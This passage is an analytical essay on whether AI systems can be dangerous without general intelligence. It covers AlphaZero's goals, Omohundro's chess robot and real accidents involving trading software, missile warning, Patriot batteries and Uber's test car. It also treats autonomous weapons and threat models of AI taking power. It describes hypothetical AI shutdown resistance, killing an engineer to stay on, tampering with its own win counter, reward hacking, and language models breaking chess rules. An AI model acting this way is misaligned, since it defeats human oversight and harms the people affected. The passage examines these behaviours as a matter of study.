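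They treat desires as dispositions to act, and they call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a variety of situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a new desire to eat the salad. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A general agent needs productive desires.
2. An agent can acquire a new desire only by deriving it from desires it already has or through an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
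3. A desire that an agent derives is never more productive than the desires it came from.
4. AlphaZero's desires concern nothing except the arrangement of pieces on a board.
5. So AlphaZero cannot make itself a general agent.

Premise 2 rests on a difference between beliefs and desires. If you believe it is raining, you can look out of the window and find that you are wrong. But nothing you see there can show you that you ought to want rain, unless you already want something that rain would help with. Learning about the world can therefore correct an agent's beliefs and reveal new ways to get what it wants, but it cannot give the agent an entirely new purpose.

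Jebari and Lundborg support premise 3 with the example of a pawn move. AlphaZero can use its desire for a winning position to derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but it could never derive the desire to win from the desire to move the pawn. They support premise 4 by distinguishing AlphaZero's desire from the broader desire to win chess matches. A machine with that broader desire and enough knowledge of the world would try to persuade people to play against it. A machine that wanted to make paper clips could come to want to beat AlphaZero, if winning led to more paper clips. AlphaZero could not come to want paper clips, because they have no bearing on any chess position.

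A man who wants only to repay one debt may come to want money, which is useful for almost everything. His case seems to contradict premise 3, but Jebari and Lundborg could answer that his original desire was already productive, since it could have led him to look for work, sell his car or rob a bank. However, premise 3 then follows almost directly from their definition of a productive desire, and the argument depends mainly on premise 4. AlphaZero's desire is unproductive because the program knows only about board positions and can only choose moves.

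Jebari and Lundborg apply the same reasoning to a game described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a computer controls a character that must save sheep in a maze without being killed by a wolf. Tegmark thought the computer would learn to keep the character alive in order to save sheep. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it would learn only which sequence of left, right, up and down gets the highest score, and would not avoid a different predator. Whether it would avoid one surely depends on its training. A program that had practised in one maze might well fail against a new predator, but one that had practised in thousands of mazes with many kinds of predator might not.

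Jebari and Lundborg also consider machines that work in the physical world. A robot lawnmower might discover that fallen sticks get in its way and come to want to remove the tree. They think this description credits the mower with a broader desire than it has. A Roomba, for example, behaves as though it wanted a clean floor, but its instructions are closer to "turn at a random angle after each bump."

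The outside influences in premise 2 cause more trouble for the argument. A neural network starts with random settings and no desires, even in Jebari and Lundborg's undemanding sense. After training, it has a disposition to win at chess or some other game. It had no earlier desire to derive this from, so the training must have produced it. New desires can therefore arise whenever developers train a system further, which they do all the time.

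Jebari and Lundborg can say that training is an outside influence, so the network still did not acquire the desire by itself. That is true if "AlphaZero" means only the trained network, but if it also includes the procedure that adjusts the network, the desire arose within the system. It would be strange to call this larger system a general agent from the start just because the procedure can train networks for many tasks, since the procedure only adjusts numbers to reduce an error. Bostrom's example of a powerful search process was simulated evolution, which also works without foresight.

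The conclusion about AlphaZero still holds. Its training consists entirely of board positions and results, so only better chess can earn a reward, however long training continues. This argument is much less reassuring about a system whose training covers more of the world. A language model, for example, learns to predict text written by people pursuing all kinds of goals, and it may learn to imitate their pursuit of those goals as well as their wording.

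Jebari and Lundborg describe a more dangerous machine, which they call Iron Ore AI. It has the productive desire to make pig iron from iron ore, but so little knowledge and intelligence that its makers take it for a specialised system. As it becomes more intelligent, it discovers that there is plenty of ore under people's homes and that the best way to get it is to remove the homes. It also learns that people resent this, so it plans how to stop them from interfering. Jebari and Lundborg distinguish Iron Ore AI from AlphaZero because Iron Ore AI had a productive desire all along and lacked only the ability to act on it.

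Jebari and Lundborg think nobody is likely to build a general agent by mistake, though they leave a thorough defence of this view for elsewhere. The view is less comforting now that companies build general-purpose agents deliberately. Also, while Iron Ore AI is too limited to do anything except smelt iron, it behaves just like a specialised machine, so its makers could not tell which kind they had by watching it. Jebari and Lundborg still conclude that monitoring and guiding the development of AI is both feasible and desirable.

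### The robot that stops people from unplugging it

Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives this robot a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number based on how many games the robot wins against good players. The robot always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

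Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if an engineer unplugs it, and there is a 50% chance that the engineer will. Barricading the socket would take as long as winning ten games but reduce that chance to 10%.

| Action | Chance of staying on | Wins if it stays on | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep playing | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Barricade the socket | 90% | 990 | 891 |

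Omohundro imagines a chess robot that barricades its power socket to stop an engineer from unplugging it. The robot need not fear death or dislike the engineer to do this, because staying on lets it win more games. Its utility function gives no weight to the engineer's life, so Omohundro thinks it would kill an engineer who kept trying to unplug it. The same calculation would lead it to rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

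Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that anything trying to accomplish something will resist being turned off, including committees, companies and bacteria. Existing chess engines are counterexamples. Stockfish is trying to win in both Dennett's and Soares's senses, and it cannot win if someone turns it off, yet it never resists.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) argues that a chess program searches a space of possible moves that people have defined, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would let it examine more of the possible games of chess, but would not lead it to consider robbing a bank. The writer accepts that a program with a larger space could do such things. For example, a military drone that can already find and kill combatants might well kill its opponent if people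 taught it chess.

This explains why Stockfish is harmless, but it doesn't refute Omohundro, because the robot he imagined has the larger space. In Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a talk from the previous year, he limits his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, which take actions in the world and can to some degree foresee their effects. To behave as he describes, the robot would have to:

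- know that it is a machine and that it will play no more chess if someone unplugs it;
- understand people well enough to predict that someone may do so, and what would prevent it;
- care about games that it has not started yet, and not only about the current position;
- be able to do things other than make chess moves;
- work out plans for situations that its designers did not prepare it for.

No chess engine meets any of these conditions. Stockfish scores a move by the positions that could follow it, and none of those positions represents a power cut. AlphaZero's training games ended only in ways that DeepMind's version of the rules allowed, so it could not learn to connect a move with being switched off.

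DeepMind could have trained AlphaZero to behave as if it wanted to avoid interruptions. If DeepMind had interrupted training games at random and recorded each interrupted game as a loss for the player who was ahead, longer games would have been more likely to be interrupted, so the training would have rewarded quick wins. But AlphaZero could only have avoided interruptions by playing for an early checkmate, and it could not have stopped anyone from unplugging it.

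Together, the conditions come close to describing general intelligence. Omohundro's robot is therefore good evidence that a harmless-sounding goal does not make a capable machine harmless, but it is not an example of a dangerous narrow system. Self-protection alone can be very simple. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low because its designers programmed it to. Omohundro's robot has to work out that it needs to stay on, and then find a way to do so.

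Omohundro also pointed out a problem that would arise much earlier. A chess robot might store a count of its wins in memory. If its utility function rewarded a higher count, its best strategy would be to change the number without playing any chess. He thought the solution was to define utility in terms of what people want to happen in the world. That has proved difficult even in simple video games.

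### Narrow programs with the wrong goal

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had used those points as the program's reward. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered in circles there to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. Even so, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

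If a full two-minute race had 30 targets, and the lagoon offered three targets every eight seconds, circling there would collect 45 targets in the same time. A training procedure that compares only scores would favour circling, because the score doesn't reflect the purpose of a race.

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues found a different fault in 2022 using CoinRun, a game in which the player's character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. This time the reward matched what the researchers wanted, because the agents received it for getting the coin. In the training levels, however, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained agents often ran past it to the right-hand end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

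During training, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end had always earned the same reward, so the agents had no way to learn which mattered. Varying the coin's position in a small share of the training levels made the mistake less common. This remedy is easy once somebody has noticed the problem, but designers of a more complicated system may not know which two behaviors their training rewards equally.

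The result fits another claim by Soares, that a system may learn to pursue an outcome other than the one its training rewarded. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it did so by giving them desires for food, comfort and company, and people with those desires later invented birth control. The result also exposes a weakness in the Human Progress proposal, because a system that accepted every shutdown during its tests might have learned to do so only in conditions like those in the tests.

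The boat program and the CoinRun agents pursued the wrong result without needing general intelligence. They did not have to acquire broader desires, which Jebari and Lundborg say AlphaZero cannot do, or understand that anyone might switch them off. The CoinRun agents also persisted in Soares's sense, since they got past obstacles in levels they had not seen. Knowing that a program will stay narrow is therefore not enough to show that its goal is safe. People also need to know what the program has learned to bring about, which they may not be able to tell from a high score.

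How a program can pursue a wrong result still depends on what it can do. In 2025, researchers told language models to beat a strong chess engine, and some of the models broke the rules instead of looking for better moves. Stockfish cannot do this because it can only choose among legal moves.

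## Harm done by autonomous systems without general intelligence

According to step 5 of the argument, a machine's power to harm depends on its competence, its reach and the control people have given it, not on how much it resembles people. We can't test this claim with chess, because a bad move can only lose the game. Accidents with trading software, missile-warning systems, air defences and cars are better evidence, since all involved machines without general intelligence.

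### Grading what a system can affect

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system's efficacy, its power to affect its surroundings, by both how much it can change and where it operates. In simulated surroundings, such as a game, people can usually reset whatever the system has done. In mediated surroundings, the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. In physical surroundings, it changes objects directly, and some of those changes are permanent.

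| Surroundings | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Except for systems that only observe, each score is the sum of 1, 2 or 3 points for the degree of impact and 0, 1 or 2 points for the surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores as a rough guide for use before anyone has studied a particular system in detail.

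They give AlphaGo E.1 because it can affect only the outcome of a game. The eye-screening classifier IDx-DR would get E.2, since patients and clinic staff act on its results and it can give them only a few different instructions. They did not score any weapons, but a landmine would get E.3 because it can take only one action, but that action is physical. A drone that searches an area and attacks what it recognises would get at least E.4, their score for a Waymo driverless car. A landmine would therefore rank two levels above AlphaGo, which is far more sophisticated.

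Some systems don't fit the table. A trading program sends orders to a stock exchange with no person in between but moves no physical objects, so its surroundings are neither mediated nor physical. A missile-warning system only observes, which suggests E.0, but its reports could lead people to start a nuclear war, which suggests E.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the table may need other dimensions, including speed and reversibility. Speed was important in several of the accidents.

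### Knight Capital's trading program

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, called SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 it sent millions of orders that nobody wanted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened:

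1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to tell it when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.
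5. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, they switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing told it to stop.

In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. The trades also moved the prices of dozens of stocks, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

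Knight had given the program complete control over sending orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the program when the account exceeded it. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen but could not tell where they came from. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

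A person filling 212 small orders by hand would surely have noticed the problem long before the millionth trade, but preventing the loss did not require that much intelligence. The SEC says a simple double-check of the installation could have averted it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that identified the error as "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Even a program that only compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could have caught the fault.

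### The satellites that reported missiles

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Its satellites were designed to detect the heat of rocket engines. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, at an angle the system's designers had not planned for.

The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had been far from certain, but had reasoned that a real American attack would start with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new system, and no ground radar had confirmed the launches.

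Nobody died, and historians disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have doubted the report even if he had endorsed it. The computer could do even less than Petrov, because Soviet leaders had given it no control over the missiles. If they had connected its warning directly to a launch order, a false alarm caused by a reflection from a cloud could have killed millions of people.

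Petrov's case is the strongest support for the view that general intelligence prevents harm. He drew on his knowledge of how countries fight wars, which the satellite system could not represent. Real attacks are also so rare that almost any alarm is likely to be false, even from a fairly accurate detector. But a rule requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor would have given the same protection, and another officer with the same general intelligence might have believed the alarm.

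### The Patriot batteries

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them by features such as speed, height and direction. Operators can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

In March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The operators thought it was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British military inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the conditions in Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed too, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to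 see what other units were tracking.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

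A US Defense Science Board task force later reviewed Patriot's performance and concluded that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights and the enemy fired few missiles. In such conditions, even a low rate of misclassification endangers many friendly aircraft.

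The operators of the first battery could have held fire, just as Petrov doubted his alarm, but they had been told to trust the computer, had only a minute and believed they were the target. Supervision by generally intelligent people therefore gave little protection. Narrower criteria, working identification signals or a link to other radars would probably have helped more than a smarter computer.

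### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the seconds before the collision. The table, based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the system classified Herzberg.

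| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between staying still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
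| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never predicted that she would cross in front of it. Whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to calculate her direction. The NTSB found that the system's design also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

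When the system finally recognised the danger, it did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. Afterwards it could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

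By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped without an emergency manoeuvre if the system had predicted Herzberg's path when it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The system could increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second, to a maximum of 7. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its speed at that moment, and it had about 50. With 1.2 seconds left, it had only about 23 metres.

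People had formally ceded little control, because the operator was supposed to watch the road and keep her hands near the wheel, and Uber's designers relied on her to handle emergencies. In practice she left the driving to the car and spent about a third of the time it was moving looking down towards her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up only one second before it. The NTSB called her distraction the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs.

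Fixing the fault did not require general intelligence. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have braked more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The Volvo also came with a simpler emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement, its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the others. This suggests that a simpler system could have saved her life, although Volvo had an interest in the result and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

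### Driverless cars that crash less often

Waymo's cars appear to have a better safety record than Uber's self-driving cars, even though they can do much the same things on the road and have nobody behind the wheel. This suggests that giving a machine more control does not always make it more dangerous.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million miles of driverless travel between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, and people driving the same distance would have had about 200. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher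 in Austin, where the sample was small.

The comparison took a lot of judgement, because companies have to report even minor scrapes by driverless cars, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each description and decided whether a reasonable driver would have called the police. The comparison was also limited because Waymo's cars did not use freeways in that period and often drove empty, which left fewer people in them to injure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

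The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It finds that Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployment than human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo.

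Waymo has published more recent but less independent figures. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and for unreported injury crashes. Its figures leave out freeways, and it lists an officer of IIHS among its research partners.

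The three analyses share some data, so they don't independently confirm one another. But all three support the conclusion that a narrow system can operate in the physical world with little supervision and still cause less harm than people do. Waymo's cars have no driver who could be drunk or distracted by a phone, and the company limits them to places where it has tested them. An average crash rate is less informative about rare faults that every car shares. If a human driver misjudges an unusual situation, other drivers may still handle it correctly, but a fault in Waymo's software could affect the whole fleet at once.

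### Weapons that select their own targets

Weapons are meant to do harm, unlike most of the machines in these accidents. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting a target means choosing the particular object to attack, and engaging it means firing at it or steering a weapon into it.

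The distinction between selecting a target and engaging it matters because many weapons only engage. A pilot who picks out a tank and launches a missile that follows it has selected the target. A drone that searches a valley and attacks any object its software classifies as a tank selects its own targets, so its users know only roughly what it will attack, where and when. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts mines as a rudimentary example of such a weapon.

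Weapons have selected their own targets for decades without trained classifiers. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy introduced around 1980, can detect incoming missiles by radar and shoot them down without an operator's approval. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Both weapons react to fairly simple signals and don't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

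Weapons that recognise targets in camera pictures are newer, and the evidence about them is uneven.

| System | Reported ability | Source of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance kits for Ukrainian attack drones | An operator picks the target, and software follows it if jamming cuts the radio link | Public contracts, including one in 2025 for about 33,000 kits |
| Saker Scout (Ukraine) | Recognises 64 types of military object and can attack them unaided | Its maker, in 2023 |
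| V2U (Russia) | Finds and selects targets with onboard computer vision | Ukrainian military intelligence, in 2025 |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | Attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to its operator | A UN panel of experts, in 2021 |

The drones in the first row are the best documented, but a person still selects their targets. Claims about machines that select targets themselves come largely from companies with products to sell and governments at war. Ukrainian officials could examine the computer in a captured V2U, but the hardware does not show how Russian units used it. The UN panel did not say whether the Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and the drone's maker said that an operator must approve each attack. Even a video of a strike may not show whether a person or the drone chose the target. A software setting may also determine whether a drone needs approval to attack, which would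 make a ban on autonomous attacks hard to verify.

#### Rules in the United States and at the United Nations

The US Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every attack. "Appropriate" allows a lot of discretion, and a commander who decides where and when to release a drone might satisfy the requirement without choosing any particular target. Senior officials must approve many proposed weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

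States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference of the treaty's members scheduled for November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the same year. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

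UN General Assembly resolutions need only a majority to pass, but they are not binding. In December 2024, 166 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. In November 2025, more than 150 states supported another, but the United States and Russia, two of the countries most able to build these weapons, voted against it.

#### Whether such weapons would make fewer mistakes

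Supporters argue that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians. Soldiers fire out of panic, anger or exhaustion, which machines don't feel. A machine can also hold fire in a doubtful case, because losing a machine is better than losing a soldier. Some defences also have to react faster than people can. Waymo's record shows that careful engineering and restricted conditions can make a narrow system safer than the people it replaces, so the argument is a serious one.

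However, war lacks most of the conditions behind that record. Waymo's cars drove millions of miles in the cities where they now work, and every crash gave its engineers information. An army gets much less feedback, because often nobody returns to find out who a drone killed. Enemies will also disguise their vehicles and look for inputs that make a classifier fail. A picture may not show whether someone is a lawful target. The laws of war protect a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded, and a man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep.

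These problems are less serious where the task is narrow and civilians are absent. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship has few kinds of object to recognise, though the Patriot system has mistaken friendly aircraft for targets. The argument from accuracy is much weaker for a weapon that searches for people in a town.

Another objection would remain even if the machines were accurate. Chesterman separates the practical problem of managing risk, which he associates with driverless cars, from the moral question of whether anyone should delegate intentional life-and-death decisions to a machine at all. But people who raise this moral question need to explain how many additional deaths they would accept to keep the decision in human hands if machines proved more accurate.

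Wheeler suggests that systems to which people hand control, including weapons, are arguably a more pressing concern than a superintelligence with its own goals. Weapons support part of his point, since their users supply the intention to kill and the weapons need no goals of their own.

### What did the work in each accident

| Case | Competence | Reach | Speed | Control ceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
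| Knight Capital | Skilled at sending orders, unable to tell that nobody wanted them | Direct access to the stock market | Over 1,000 trades a second | All of it, with no automatic stop |
| Soviet satellites | Mistook sunlight for missiles | Only a warning to people | Left minutes to decide | None over missiles |
| Patriot | Mistook aircraft for missiles | Lethal | Left about a minute in the first case | Nearly all, through automatic fire or trust in the software |
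| Tempe | Detected a person but did not predict her path | A heavy car on a public road | Left about a second after it recognised the danger | Little in theory, nearly all in practice |

Speed and ceded control explain most of Knight's loss. The same faulty code would have done little damage if it had sent one order a minute or stopped at a limit. In the Soviet case the machine failed badly but did no harm, because it could only alert a person, who had time to think. In the Patriot accidents, ceded control and the lack of time mattered most. In Tempe, poor predictions and ineffective supervision contributed about equally, since either a better prediction or an attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg.

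Step 5 should therefore mention speed, because a supervisor who cannot react in time has in effect ceded control. It should also distinguish skill at producing effects, such as sending thousands of orders, from skill at judging which effects are wanted. The first increases the damage a system can do, while the second, as Waymo's record suggests, reduces it. A machine is especially dangerous when it has a lot of the first skill and little of the second.

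With those changes, the record supports the claim that machines can do serious harm without general intelligence or human likeness. More intelligence might have helped in each accident, but a second sensor, a spending limit or a check by a colleague would have helped too. The comparison can't show how often such accidents happen, because these four became famous for being unusual. Their actual losses ranged from no deaths to three, and from no money to $460 million, far short of the loss of human control or human extinction that many writers on AI risk have in mind.

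## Whether catastrophe requires general intelligence

Many writers on AI worry most about existential risks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines these as potential outcomes that would make humanity extinct or irreversibly reduce its potential to thrive.

People could cause a catastrophe through the machines they use, for instance if automated armies turned a border clash into a nuclear war. Those machines would not need general intelligence, because people would have supplied both the weapons and the reason for fighting. A machine could also cause a catastrophe by taking control from people and keeping it, but it is harder to imagine a machine doing this without general intelligence.

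### Catastrophes that people cause through narrow systems

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI system is and by whose decisions or mistakes are to blame. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as catastrophes. Their category of narrow AI includes systems that existed in the late 2010s, such as programs that play games or drive cars, and "robotic brains", which they expected to appear soon in military drones and home robots. The table gives their examples of catastrophes for which people would be responsible.

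| What people do | With existing narrow systems | With robotic brains |
|---|---|---|
| Make a mistake | Accident in critical infrastructure | Wrong command to a robotic army |
| Try to kill as many people as possible | Use of AI in dangerous biotechnology | Swarms of small killer drones |
| Take a risk for their own benefit | Use of AI to gain a decisive advantage over all rivals | Early adoption of untested AI |

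One of their scenarios is a computer virus that has some elements of AI and adapts to many kinds of hardware. They don't expect extinction if it affects only one kind of target, such as cars. But power generation, transport and food production increasingly depend on computers, and nuclear plants and dams become dangerous without constant maintenance. A virus that reached nearly all computers could disrupt all of these at once. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies might have time to prepare, and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems.

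Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probability of their scenarios to future work. Some of the scenarios depend on technology that does not exist, such as billions of microscopic robots. The virus is also "narrow" only in a loose sense, because they suppose it could model the outside world and use language well enough to trick people. The programs that now do this well are general language models.

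War is a more convincing example. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke point out that uncontrolled global war is one of the oldest scenarios of total disaster, and that some states already have the weapons for it. Turchin and Denkenberger think that small killer drones are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves, but that an arms race in them could destabilize the world and might lead to an accidental war.

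In a hypothetical conflict, two countries let programs answer any hostile act along their border, and each program replies with 20% more force than it last met. After ten replies the force is about six times the original, and after 20 it is 38 times. If each program instead replied with 20% less force, the 20th reply would be about 1% of the original. The escalation doesn't require either program to want a war or understand what one is. At one reply a minute, 20 replies would take 20 minutes, and the two governments would not yet have arranged to speak. An officer could review every reply but, like the Patriot crews in Iraq, might have little time to exercise judgement.

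Turchin and Denkenberger note that governments have made most decisions about nuclear weapons in advance, because leaders would have only minutes to react to a warning. A program that gave a false warning, or recommended striking first, could therefore help to start a nuclear war. Such a program would be dangerous even though the bombs would do the killing, because software can cause harm through whatever people have connected to it.

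Kasirzadeh argues that a catastrophe could build up gradually, as many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until one more shock causes a permanent collapse. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis. The usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that a catastrophe would come from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources.

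Kasirzadeh's illustration takes place in 2040. Fake videos have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario does not need any single system that could destroy civilisation by itself. It includes AI agents with fairly broad abilities, but she says her core argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme abilities in particular domains.

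She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more closely connected, and cites COVID-19, which began as a local outbreak and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Connections also help with recovery, since undamaged regions can send food and engineers to damaged ones.

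Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Until somebody does that work, the hypothesis describes how catastrophe could happen but gives little idea of how likely it is.

A machine can also do serious harm with very little agency. Suppose a bank instructs a trading program to make as much money as it can from a fixed fund, and the program's best trades turn out to exploit confidential information about the bank's customers. The program has no goal beyond its instructions. If it had chosen that goal itself, it would be more of an agent, but the customers would lose the same amount. Agency does affect how easily people can stop the harm, because a system that works around obstacles may also work around attempts to stop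 it.

### What a machine would need to take control

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes three properties of the kind of machine that might take power from people. The table compares these properties with AlphaZero's.

| Property | Definition | Does AlphaZero have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | It outperforms the best humans at tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion | No, because skill at board games gives hardly any power |
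| Agentic planning | It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world | Only within a game |
| Strategic awareness | Its models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world | No, because it represents only board positions |

AlphaZero comes closest on planning. Dung says in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a system can plan, at least minimally, if it has learned to value some things because they lead to others. Programs trained by reinforcement learning can do this because they are trained to increase their total reward over time, not just the reward from the next step. AlphaZero does it when it gives up a piece for a later advantage.

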